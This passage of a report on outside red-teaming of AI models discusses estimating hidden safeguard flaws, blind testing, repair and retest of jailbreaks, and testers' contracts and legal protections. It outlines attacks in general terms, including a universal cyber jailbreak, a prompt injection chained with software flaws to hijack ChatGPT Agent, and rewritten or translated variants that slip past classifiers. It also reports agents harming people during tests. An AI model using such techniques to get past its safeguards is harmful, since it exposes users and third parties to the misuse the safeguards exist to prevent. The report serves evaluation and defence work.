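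Estimating easy and hard flaws separately would correct this in theory. Geer repeats this advice from earlier research on design reviews, but it works only if reviewers found some of the same flaws in each group. Here the two teams would have an average of 0.3 hard flaws in common, so they would usually share none and couldn't make the estimate. For AI safeguards, the hard flaws probably matter most, since a skilled attacker will look for what others missed.

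Briand and colleagues tested the method on real requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected and whose defects the researchers knew. One of these, for a cash machine, was 17 pages long and contained 29 defects. For every possible combination of inspectors on each document, the researchers compared the estimated number of defects with the known number. The estimates were mostly too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or more, the best versions were those that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their typical error was between 5 and 16 per cent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise found that unmet assumptions lead to underestimates, and proposed a correction based on experience.

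Comparing one developer's results with one outside team's therefore gives a crude estimate that is probably too low. Geer proposed three or more independent penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into the same target. A competition could include more tests. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) treats successive batches of reports from a crowd of software testers as repeated captures. In its example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, and the estimated total is 24.

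There may be no fixed total of flaws to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. That seems at least as likely for language models, which accept almost any text as input. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in step with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The estimate is better read as the number of flaws that teams like these would find with similar methods. If every team reports nothing, the estimate can't be made, and testers have only the kind of calculation in the previous section and the 3/n bound.

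### The case for keeping outsiders in the dark

Someone who knows what another examiner concluded may lean towards the same conclusion, an effect psychologists call anchoring. No controlled study appears to have compared red-teamers who saw earlier results with red-teamers who attacked the same AI model without seeing them. Penetration testing provides little evidence either. Geer thought controlled experiments on finding vulnerabilities were impossible, because the finders vary so much in skill and the best of them don't talk. Breast screening and forensic science provide better evidence, because in those fields a second person often checks the first person's judgement.

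Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England. Two readers examined each woman's X-rays, and at some centres the second could see the first's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests after her first screening, second readers agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared her, second readers recalled her 2.3 per cent of the time, whether or not they could see the decision.

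The study was observational, and the centres may have differed in other ways. Even first readers, who had no earlier decision to influence them, recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind. The study is still some evidence against the idea that a clean internal result makes the next person careless. The comparison with red-teaming is loose, though. A reader looks at the whole X-ray whatever a colleague has decided, whereas a red-teamer chooses where to look, and a developer's list could easily affect that choice.

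A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger effect in a programme where no third reader settled disagreements. Screening caught 83 per cent of cancers when the second reader was blind and 76 per cent otherwise, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

Two people can share blind spots even if the second doesn't see the first's results. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, another Dutch study, adding a blinded second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings and the share of women recalled from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent. The second reader accounted for only about one in nine of the cancers found. That gain is worthwhile in cancer screening, but the readers had similar training and examined the same images. An outside red team has more scope to differ from the first team.

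Forensic examiners can contradict their own earlier judgements. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners were shown prints they had judged before and told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17 per cent of their judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias. Scurich and Albright want laboratories to stop using second examiners who know the first examiner's conclusion, because such checks tend to reinforce errors. They admit that how well blind checking works also needs more research.

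*Science, evidence, law, and justice* uses a statistical analysis by Bill Thompson to counter some forensic scientists' view that context makes their decisions more accurate. Thompson found that irrelevant information can lower the amount of evidence an examiner requires for a match, which can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. A red-teamer who has just read about ten successful jailbreaks might similarly accept a vague answer as another success.

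Unlike a suspect's confession, which is irrelevant to whether two fingerprints match, a developer's earlier attacks are highly relevant to where a tester should look next. The evidence from forensic science therefore supports delaying access to the records, but not withholding them altogether. *Biased and Biasing* supports delay even for relevant information. It describes how the FBI, after wrongly identifying a man named Mayfield, moved towards having examiners study the evidence before the suspect's material, partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in the case.

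Red-teamers could inherit a developer's way of thinking even if no particular result influences them. If a developer sorts its attacks into biology, hacking and violence, outsiders will probably organise their work the same way. They could then easily miss faults that don't fall under any subject, such as the gaps UK AISI found in 2025 in how OpenAI had connected its moderation systems.

The developer also decides what to disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows whether a company "softened or withheld" negative findings. Charnock and colleagues mention a subtler problem, in which a company reports only results obtained with safeguards on, so the model looks less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

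In the earlier example, suppose the developer ran three independent internal campaigns, each with a 60 per cent chance of catching the flaw, and shares one clean result if it has any. Of the 60 flawed models that pass the outside test, about 47 will have at least one clean campaign to share. A model with a shared clean result then has a 47 in 147, or 32 per cent, chance of being flawed. An outsider who took that result at face value, unaware that it had been selected, would put the chance at 19 per cent.

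Outside testers cannot check some of a company's claims, even honest ones. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the internal test was broken and would have caught nothing, the 19 per cent rises to about 24. METR relied on OpenAI's checklist answers about GPT-5, which it could not check. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits but consider the top two not yet feasible. Each level relies less on the company's word than the one below it, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

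### Test blind, then open the records

Outsiders can get most of the benefits of both approaches by testing blind first and reading the developer's records afterwards. Forensic scientists have a similar procedure, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts form an opinion from the evidence itself before receiving other relevant information. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. Information that is objective, relevant and unlikely to cause bias comes first.

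Applied to red-teaming, the procedure might go like this:

1. The outsiders write down their plan. The developer gives a dated copy of its test records to someone whom neither side controls.
2. The developer supplies what the testers need to begin: its rules on forbidden answers, a working configuration and a few benchmark scores for checking the connection.
3. The outsiders attack the model without knowing which attacks the developer tried or which worked, and they record their own findings and failures.
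4. Both sides open the records, count the flaws they have in common and look into any disagreements.
5. The outsiders spend the rest of their time on areas that neither team has covered.

UK AISI already does part of the first step by preparing its experiments and draft report in advance, leaving only details such as the final prompts for later. The International Network considers this good practice. Depositing the records would stop a developer from choosing what to share after seeing the outsiders' findings, though it couldn't prove that the copy was complete.

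The benchmark scores in the second step are a deliberate exception to blindness. Testers can use them to detect a broken connection, which could otherwise waste the whole blind stage, and a score on a public test reveals very little about where the safeguards are weak.

Blinding also has to hold in practice. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that reporting systems in Britain let second readers see the first reader's opinion. A tester who talks to the developer's engineers every day may learn the main earlier findings without opening a file.

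Blind testing takes time that a tester could spend on known gaps. In the running example, suppose the outsiders divide their week equally between blind and informed testing, and find flaws at a steady rate within each half. The internal test misses 40 of every 100 flawed models. The blind half catches about 23 per cent of those 40, and the informed half catches about 45 per cent of the rest, which leaves 17. If every test comes back clean, the chance of a flaw is 17 in 117 (the 17 flawed models plus 100 sound ones), or 14.5 per cent. The chance would be 11 per cent if the outsiders had read the records on the first day, and 19 per cent if they had never read them but knew that the internal result was clean.

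Giving up those few percentage points lets the testers learn how far to trust the numbers. If the blind stage turns up flaws that the developer missed, the developer's detection rate is lower than it looked. If it turns up only flaws already in the records, the outsiders may be missing the same flaws as the developer, and they should change their methods before trusting a clean result in the second half.

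Sharing earlier results at the start makes sense when the only aim is to find and fix flaws quickly, as when Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI its record of known weaknesses. But findings from testers who have seen such a record can't support a capture–recapture estimate of how many flaws remain. A blind stage, in which testers work without seeing earlier results, is worthwhile when somebody has to judge that number, as a government or a board might before a release.

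Few testers have enough time to test well both with and without the earlier records. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and splitting them would probably have left too little time for either. Where several organisations test the same model, the developer could give the records to one of them and keep the others blind. Three blind outside teams and the developer's own team would make four independent searches, the minimum that Briand and colleagues recommend, although four teams may need to take more care than four inspectors would when they disagree about what counts as one flaw. Meanwhile, the informed team could start on the gaps in the earlier testing on the first day.

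## Fixing, retesting and whether the tested version is the released one

Finding a flaw makes a model safer only if the developer repairs it and the repair works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes the company's response to a reported jailbreak as "reproduce, mitigate and retest".

### From a report to a repair

The developer's staff first try to reproduce the reported attack. They need the exact messages, the model version and a list of the safeguards that were on. Even with these, they may fail because the attack works only some of the time, or because the tester who reported it used a special endpoint that behaves differently from the product. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that the report was wrong.

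Developers then judge how serious the flaw is. When private testing firms reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether each one produced forbidden answers on several examples. It then tried the attacks on longer tests such as CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks on which an agent may call its tools hundreds of times. OpenAI gave the highest priority to attacks that kept working through long tasks. Other companies may rank the same attack differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make it easier to compare one company's "high-severity" findings with another's.

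The repair depends on where the fault lies:

- Retraining the model changes what it refuses. It is slow and can alter other behaviour.
- Updating a classifier leaves the model as it is, but a stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate work.
- Correcting the configuration closes gaps between components, such as a route by which text reaches the model without passing a filter.
- Tightening enforcement, for example by banning accounts after fewer warnings, leaves the attack working but makes it more expensive to develop.

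UK AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI led to fixes of several of these kinds. Broad fixes tend to stop more attacks but also inconvenience more users. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

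### Two harmless flaws in ChatGPT Agent

A flaw that looks harmless by itself can become serious when combined with another. In July 2025 a CAISI team tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The team had early access, which helped it understand the system, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities of a kind found in ordinary software. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI.

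The team then combined the two flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

OpenAI says that CAISI reported the attack immediately and that OpenAI fixed it within one business day. That speed is plausible, because engineers can fix ordinary software without retraining a model, and breaking one link is enough to stop a chain of exploits. But the other links may still work. The hijacking method might remain usable for another purpose if OpenAI fixed only the two software flaws, and someone with a new method could exploit those flaws again if it blocked only the hijacking. OpenAI doesn't say which links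 it repaired, or whether CAISI tried the attack again afterwards.

A retest needs more attempts when the original attack was unreliable. An attack that works half the time will fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so five failures after a repair are good evidence that something has changed. But an attack that works one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59 per cent of the time even without a repair, and the retester would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

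### Why similar attacks may still work

Repairs often fit the reported attack too closely. Suppose a jailbreak works because it splits a dangerous request across several messages, and the developer retrains a classifier on 20 copies of it. The classifier may learn to recognise only their shared wording, so an attacker who rewrites the messages would get through again. Classifiers also miss some cases from the start. In a deliberately difficult test set, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases and 94.8 per cent of the biological ones.

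Testers can check for this problem by writing variants of the attack that each change one feature, such as the wording, language, format or number of messages. In a hypothetical retest, the original jailbreak worked on 90 of 100 harmful requests before the repair and works on none afterwards. The tester tries 20 variants, and five still work on most of the requests. If all five are translations, the classifier has probably learned to spot the attack only in English, and the developer knows what to fix next.

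The tester should withhold some variants of the attack so that the developer can't train on all of them. The tester should also send harmless requests that resemble the attack. Otherwise, if the attack is in French, a classifier that blocks everything in French would pass the retest.

OpenAI reports testing the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on GPT-5.6 before and after further repairs. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the CyberGym tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced the model's skills. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks, so the safeguards were already stopping about seven in eight of the tasks the jailbroken model could otherwise solve. After the repairs, the attack's success rate fell to 0 per cent.

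OpenAI claims the zero only for "this attack". A real attacker can change the attack, so UK AISI's expectation that more testing would find similar jailbreaks is a better guide to an attacker's chances. A fix aimed at a whole class of attacks, like Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards in 2025, is more likely to stop variants too.

### A repair that UK AISI could not confirm

The person who found a flaw is usually the best person to retest it, because they know why the attack worked and what they would have tried next. In 2026, UK AISI was unable to retest a flaw it had found in GPT-5.5.

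OpenAI gave UK AISI a set of malicious cyber requests that its safeguards were supposed to block. In six hours, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak that got forbidden content for every request, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check the final configuration because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the same account in its summary of the institute's report.

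The Decoder reports that the problem was in the "deployed version", which would mean the public also had the faulty configuration. OpenAI's system card, which is closer to the events, refers only to the version OpenAI gave UK AISI and leaves open whether the public version had the same fault.

OpenAI also writes in the card that its final launch configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". These were separate campaigns by other outside testers, so the statement doesn't confirm that UK AISI's jailbreak no longer worked. OpenAI says of that jailbreak only that it updated the safeguards.

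The six-hour figure therefore applies to a configuration that OpenAI had changed by launch. The updates may have made the released model much harder to break, or they may have stopped only one form of the attack. UK AISI was still succeeding against GPT-5.6 a few months later, which makes it doubtful that OpenAI had solved the general problem, although both the model and its safeguards had changed by then.

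A short check before the retest might have caught the mistake. The developer could send a few requests that the new configuration should block and a few that it should allow, then give the tester the results with an identifier for the configuration. The tester would repeat the requests before spending any time on attacks, and a different result would reveal the fault.

### Running old attacks on new models

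Software engineers often keep a test for each bug they fix and run it on every later version, because new changes can bring old bugs back. They call this regression testing. OpenAI does the same with jailbreaks. Shortly before Astra's release, it said it was checking that all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the claim more briefly. Neither announcement gives the number of old attacks or defines "covered". It could mean that the model refuses, that a classifier blocks the answer, or that a monitor only flags the account for later review.

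Fixes that worked on old models can fail on new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to write something harmful. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each. Refusals can also become less reliable from one model to the next. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, which it runs without the other safeguards, the failure rate rose from 3.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 4.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 5.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra's was only 0.2 per cent.

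An old attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as relying on a tool the product no longer has. Testers can check for this by running the attack with the blocking turned off, as OpenAI did with its CyberGym jailbreak. If the attack still produces nothing useful, its failure on the protected model is no evidence that the safeguards work.

### One version, one configuration, one date

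An outside test result holds for one model version, with one safeguard configuration, on one date. Changing any of the three can greatly change the result.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on office tasks designed to tempt it into mistakes. The model caused unintended harm, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment, in 18.8 per cent of cases. When it also received a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0 per cent. For unauthorised transactions alone, the rate fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. OpenAI provides the policy by default, so the rates measured without it are a poor guide to what users experience.

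The same model may have different safeguards for different users on the same day. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers risky, and lets vetted security researchers get help that it denies to everyone else. Models released together can also have different safeguards. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its family, launched without the activation classifiers that protect Sol and Terra, so a test that found no flaws in Sol's safeguards would not apply to Luna.

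A product's name doesn't identify a fixed model either. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models, and warns that these scores may differ from the ones it published at launch. OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for a Luna update dated 29 October, 37 days later. A careful outside test of the September version could have been out of date before the tester published it.

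Testers often examine a stand-in for the released model. Apollo Research tested what OpenAI calls a representative checkpoint of GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats most GPT-5.5 safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with extra computing in parallel. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Relying on GPT-5.5 results is reasonable for many kinds of refusal, but readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement about where the extra computing matters.

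Readers may be unable to reconcile two reports of the same evaluation if the reports omit the version and date. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and gives it an average success rate of 66.7 per cent on expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch gives two of ten and 71.4 per cent. UK AISI may have tested a later version, repeated some runs or changed the scoring. The two accounts don't show which explanation is right, though the differences are too small to affect any conclusion about the model.

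### What a report needs to record

To judge whether a result still applies, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model version, and how it differs from the released one;
- which safeguards were on, in which versions, and for what type of account;
- the dates of the test and of any later change to the system;
- how much effort the tester spent and what special access they had;
- what the developer repaired, and whether it tested variants;
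- who retested the repair, on which configuration, and with what result.

The table checks what OpenAI wrote about outside tests of safeguards in two of its 2026 system cards, concentrating on cyber for GPT-5.5.

| What a reader needs | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | No identifier | No identifier, and no statement of which of the three models the testers attacked |
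| Safeguards | "Final launch configuration" for the private campaigns; an unspecified earlier one for UK AISI | An endpoint that mirrored the product for private testers; unspecified for each of UK AISI's rounds |
| Dates | None | Private testers began on 3 June and continued for over a month; none for UK AISI |
| Effort and access | Six hours for UK AISI; no details of access | "Often" within hours for UK AISI; detailed account of access |
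| Repair and variants | "Several updates"; no test of variants | Specific jailbreaks "mitigated"; UK AISI expected similar ones |
| Retest by the finder | UK AISI tried and could not verify the final configuration | Several rounds with UK AISI, but no result for the launch configuration |

The July card is better on dates and access, and OpenAI deserves credit for printing UK AISI's unfavourable expectation. That expectation is franker than the card's statement that OpenAI had "mitigated" all the private testers' findings before launch. "Mitigated" could mean anything from blocking an attack completely to making it less reliable. Neither card gives enough information to work out whether a particular jailbreak still worked on launch day or three months later.

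Astra's system card opens with a dated change log, which helps readers see when the document changed. The entries for September 2026 record clarified wording, health scores corrected after OpenAI found a misconfigured test, and appendices added on new products. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's card in a similar way on 24 April to describe the safeguards for its API. To judge whether an old test result still applied, readers would also need to know when OpenAI changed the model, its classifiers or its rules for banning accounts, and which outside tests it had repeated since.

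## The contracts, standards and laws that govern outside testing

An outside team may need the developer's permission to publish any details of its test, including exactly which version of the model it attacked, for how long and with which safeguards on. A contract signed before the test usually settles what the team may publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers tend to write a separate contract for each evaluator and that the public rarely sees the terms. OpenAI published some of its contract terms in November 2025.

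### What testers agree to

OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. The published excerpts seem to come from more than one agreement, so some clauses may not apply to every tester. The main terms are:

- Testers may use their work for research, teaching or academic publication, but not commercially.
- They must send OpenAI anything they want to publish or disclose, and wait for written approval.
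- What they learn about the company is confidential. So are their own findings and the terms of the agreement.
- In one version, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, and testers may publish non-commercial research on the public version of a model without approval.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 all came out after such a review.

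The contract defines a "non-public model" as any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish. OpenAI will probably never release a helpful-only model or an early checkpoint, so a tester's results from either stay confidential even when the product built from the same model is on sale. Testers therefore have the least freedom to publish results that required the deepest access.

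These terms also limit what outside testers can learn from one another. A tester's findings on an unreleased model are confidential, so the tester can't share them with the next team without OpenAI's consent, and a team that wants to know what an earlier one tried has to ask OpenAI. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester may need permission even to publish the rate limit it worked under.

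OpenAI argues that the agreements make it possible to share non-public information. This argument is incomplete but convincing, because no company would give a helpful-only model, or the reasoning of its monitoring system, to someone free to post it online. Brundage and colleagues note that companies in other industries routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under similar restrictions. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few of its staff may see. Theft is a real risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

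The need for secrecy justifies keeping particular facts out of a report, but it doesn't obviously justify letting the developer approve the whole report, which also gives it power over the conclusions and the timing. Suppose outsiders test 100 models and find a serious flaw in 30. If developers approve all 70 clean reports but hold back ten of the 30 that describe a flaw, readers will see 90 reports and find flaws in 22 per cent of them. They could correct for this only if they knew that 100 tests had taken place. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison from its account of the gpt-oss review, and readers know this because METR disclosed it, but they might never learn of a report that was withheld entirely.

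### Staying on good terms

Lawrence Chan warned in Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side. The best evidence for this is in the evaluator METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which lists ways in which METR's relations with the four participating companies affected its work. METR offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

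METR stands by its conclusions, and each of those choices is defensible. But each also tends to soften the report, so the public probably read a milder one than an evaluator with guaranteed access would have written. Governments are in a similar position. UK AISI was relying on cooperation that Anthropic could withdraw. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that the company's decision on Mythos 5.1 caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

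Payment can also make outside testers dependent on a developer. OpenAI's rule that no payment depends on the result removes the most direct financial incentive to report favorable findings, but testers may still hope for more work. If a firm earns $200,000 for testing one model and expects to test the next four at the same rate, it has $800,000 in future fees at stake, even though its current fee is fixed.

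METR avoids this by refusing payment for its assessments. It could afford to do so in 2026 because it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August, but few evaluators can raise that much. METR still needs the companies to give it access.

Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, and Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own conditions, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), are that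 evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those conditions and still want to protect a valuable partnership.

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors, could withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. This last remedy would change incentives the most, because an auditor that did poor work to please a client would risk losing its accreditation.

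### Testers without a contract

Someone who attacks a chatbot from an ordinary account hasn't signed a non-disclosure agreement and needs nobody's approval to publish. But they also have no permission to attack it. The developer can close the account, and the tester may worry about a lawsuit or prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether getting a model to describe a toxin counts as finding a security flaw.

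A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects testers who keep to stated conditions. A bug bounty offers limited protection of this kind because the developer invites certain attacks. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that testers follow established good practice. They also warn against a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for harm that testers cause.

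The July 2026 incidents show why that warning matters. UK AISI was testing in good faith, but its agents acted against real people and organisations. If immunity covered everything a tester's agent does, any victims would have nobody to claim against. A narrower immunity could protect testers for attacking the model and publishing the result, while leaving them responsible for damage to others.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, contains a safe harbour of this narrower kind. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. Under that procedure, the developer can't normally delay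 publication for more than 30 business days, which is much better for the evaluator than giving the developer an open-ended right of approval. However, the safe harbour mainly helps evaluators whom the developer has already accepted, so an outsider with an ordinary account may get little from it.

### Keeping a test secret from the developer

Evaluators also have confidential material, chiefly their test questions. OpenAI's published contract excerpts specify what testers must keep confidential but include no promise about the testers' questions, though OpenAI does offer zero data retention where it considers this necessary. Signatories to the EU code agree not to train models on evaluators' inputs or the resulting outputs without permission. Zero retention protects the questions better than a promise not to train on them, because staff who can read stored questions could prepare a model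 for them in other ways.

Red-teamers have to tell the developer about a successful jailbreak if they want it fixed, but they want to keep secret the variants they are saving for the retest and any methods they plan to try on the next model.

Charnock and colleagues describe two technologies that could protect both developers and evaluators. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a test could be run on a model without the evaluator seeing the model's internals or the developer seeing the questions. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a computation was done as claimed without revealing the data in it, so a developer might use one to show that a score came from a particular model. Neither is ready for routine use at this scale. Both need to become more efficient with large computations, and enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once.

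Evaluators who work inside a company have a harder time keeping their tools and tests secret. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, was due to begin a six-week assessment at OpenAI in early December 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, sets out the terms in more detail than any other published agreement of this kind. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests, but OpenAI provides the devices and infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore presumably see what Transluce runs, unless the two have a further agreement.

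### What the standards ask for

Developers increasingly cite outside tests as evidence that their models are safe enough to release, as Charnock and colleagues note, pointing to a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Several groups have therefore tried to define what an outside tester should have. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The EU code is the only one of these standards connected to law, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

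The table follows those two papers' descriptions. A dash means that the description contains no specific requirement.

| Standard | Access to the model | Time and resources | Results of earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" access | At least 20 business days for most evaluations, with adequate staff and resources | "Appropriate" information about the model |
| AEF-1 | "Sufficient technical access" to assess what is being evaluated | – | – |
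| AL1 | Black-box | – | Assertions, such as yes-or-no attestations |
| AL2 | Grey-box | – | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| AL3 | White-box | – | Full reports and red-team transcripts |
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | – | Heavy reliance on what the company provides |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the company as well as the model | – | Less reliance on the company's statements |
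| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | – | At AAL-4, enough evidence to rule out significant deception |

Much depends on the words "appropriate" and "sufficient", which a developer and a tester can interpret differently. The EU code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels match these meanings. They would use AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or a release decision that depends on the results.

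On that reading, a developer could meet the "best practice" version of the code while giving testers only a yes or no about its own tests. The correspondence is the researchers' interpretation and regulators don't have to accept it, but it shows that the wording guarantees little.

The 20-day period is more definite, and few published testing windows have lasted that long. However, the number of attempts testers can make also depends on the rate limit. In the earlier example of four testers sharing an endpoint, each tester made 2,160 attempts in five days, and a clean result ruled out success rates above 0.14 per cent in one scenario. Twenty days at the same speed would lower that threshold to about 0.035 per cent. But if the developer cut the rate limit to a tenth, the 20 days would allow 864 attempts and rule out only rates above 0.35 per cent, a weaker result than the five-day test gave.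 The code's requirement for adequate resources ought to prevent this, but a stated number of requests would be easier to enforce.

Longer windows also have a drawback. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in the 20 business days before its release, in which case testers have spent a month on a version that nobody outside the company uses.

A tester with white-box access to one model might still know nothing about how the company secures its other systems or decides what to release, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They also want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. If OpenAI's system cards had worked this way, a change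 to a classifier would have invalidated any test result that depended on the old one.

Evaluators can use a standard even if developers haven't adopted it. Transluce plans to follow AEF-1 when it describes its working conditions at OpenAI, which will let readers compare those conditions with the minimum that other evaluators consider acceptable.

### A duty to test is not a duty to disclose

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and document it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore obtain records of earlier red-teaming, but the Act gives outside testers no general right to read them.

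American states have started with auditing. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit comes closer to disclosure than a test does, because an auditor compares a company's claims with its records. The scope of the audit determines whether those records would include failed jailbreak attempts, and a company could pass an audit of its procedures without showing anyone a transcript. California's registry can help buyers find auditors, but being listed doesn't give an auditor access to a developer's files.

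The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026 by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the pledge does not settle what these outsiders will be able to see.

Officials can force the release of records when they suspect wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has opened an inquiry into the leading developers, and California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit or investigation might well uncover old test results, but only after the harm has happened, and the records go first to lawyers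 and officials rather than to the people testing the next model.

The difference between the two duties affects how much confidence a test can give. In the earlier example, learning of the developer's own clean test lowered the estimated chance of a serious flaw from 37.5 to 19 per cent. If a law requires only the outside test, outsiders are left with the higher estimate even when the developer has a clean result on file. Lawmakers may hesitate to require disclosure because transcripts of successful attacks can be misused. They could instead require a developer to deposit its records with a regulator before outside testing starts and open them to selected testers after the first stage, which would also keep that stage blind.

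### Evaluators inside the companies

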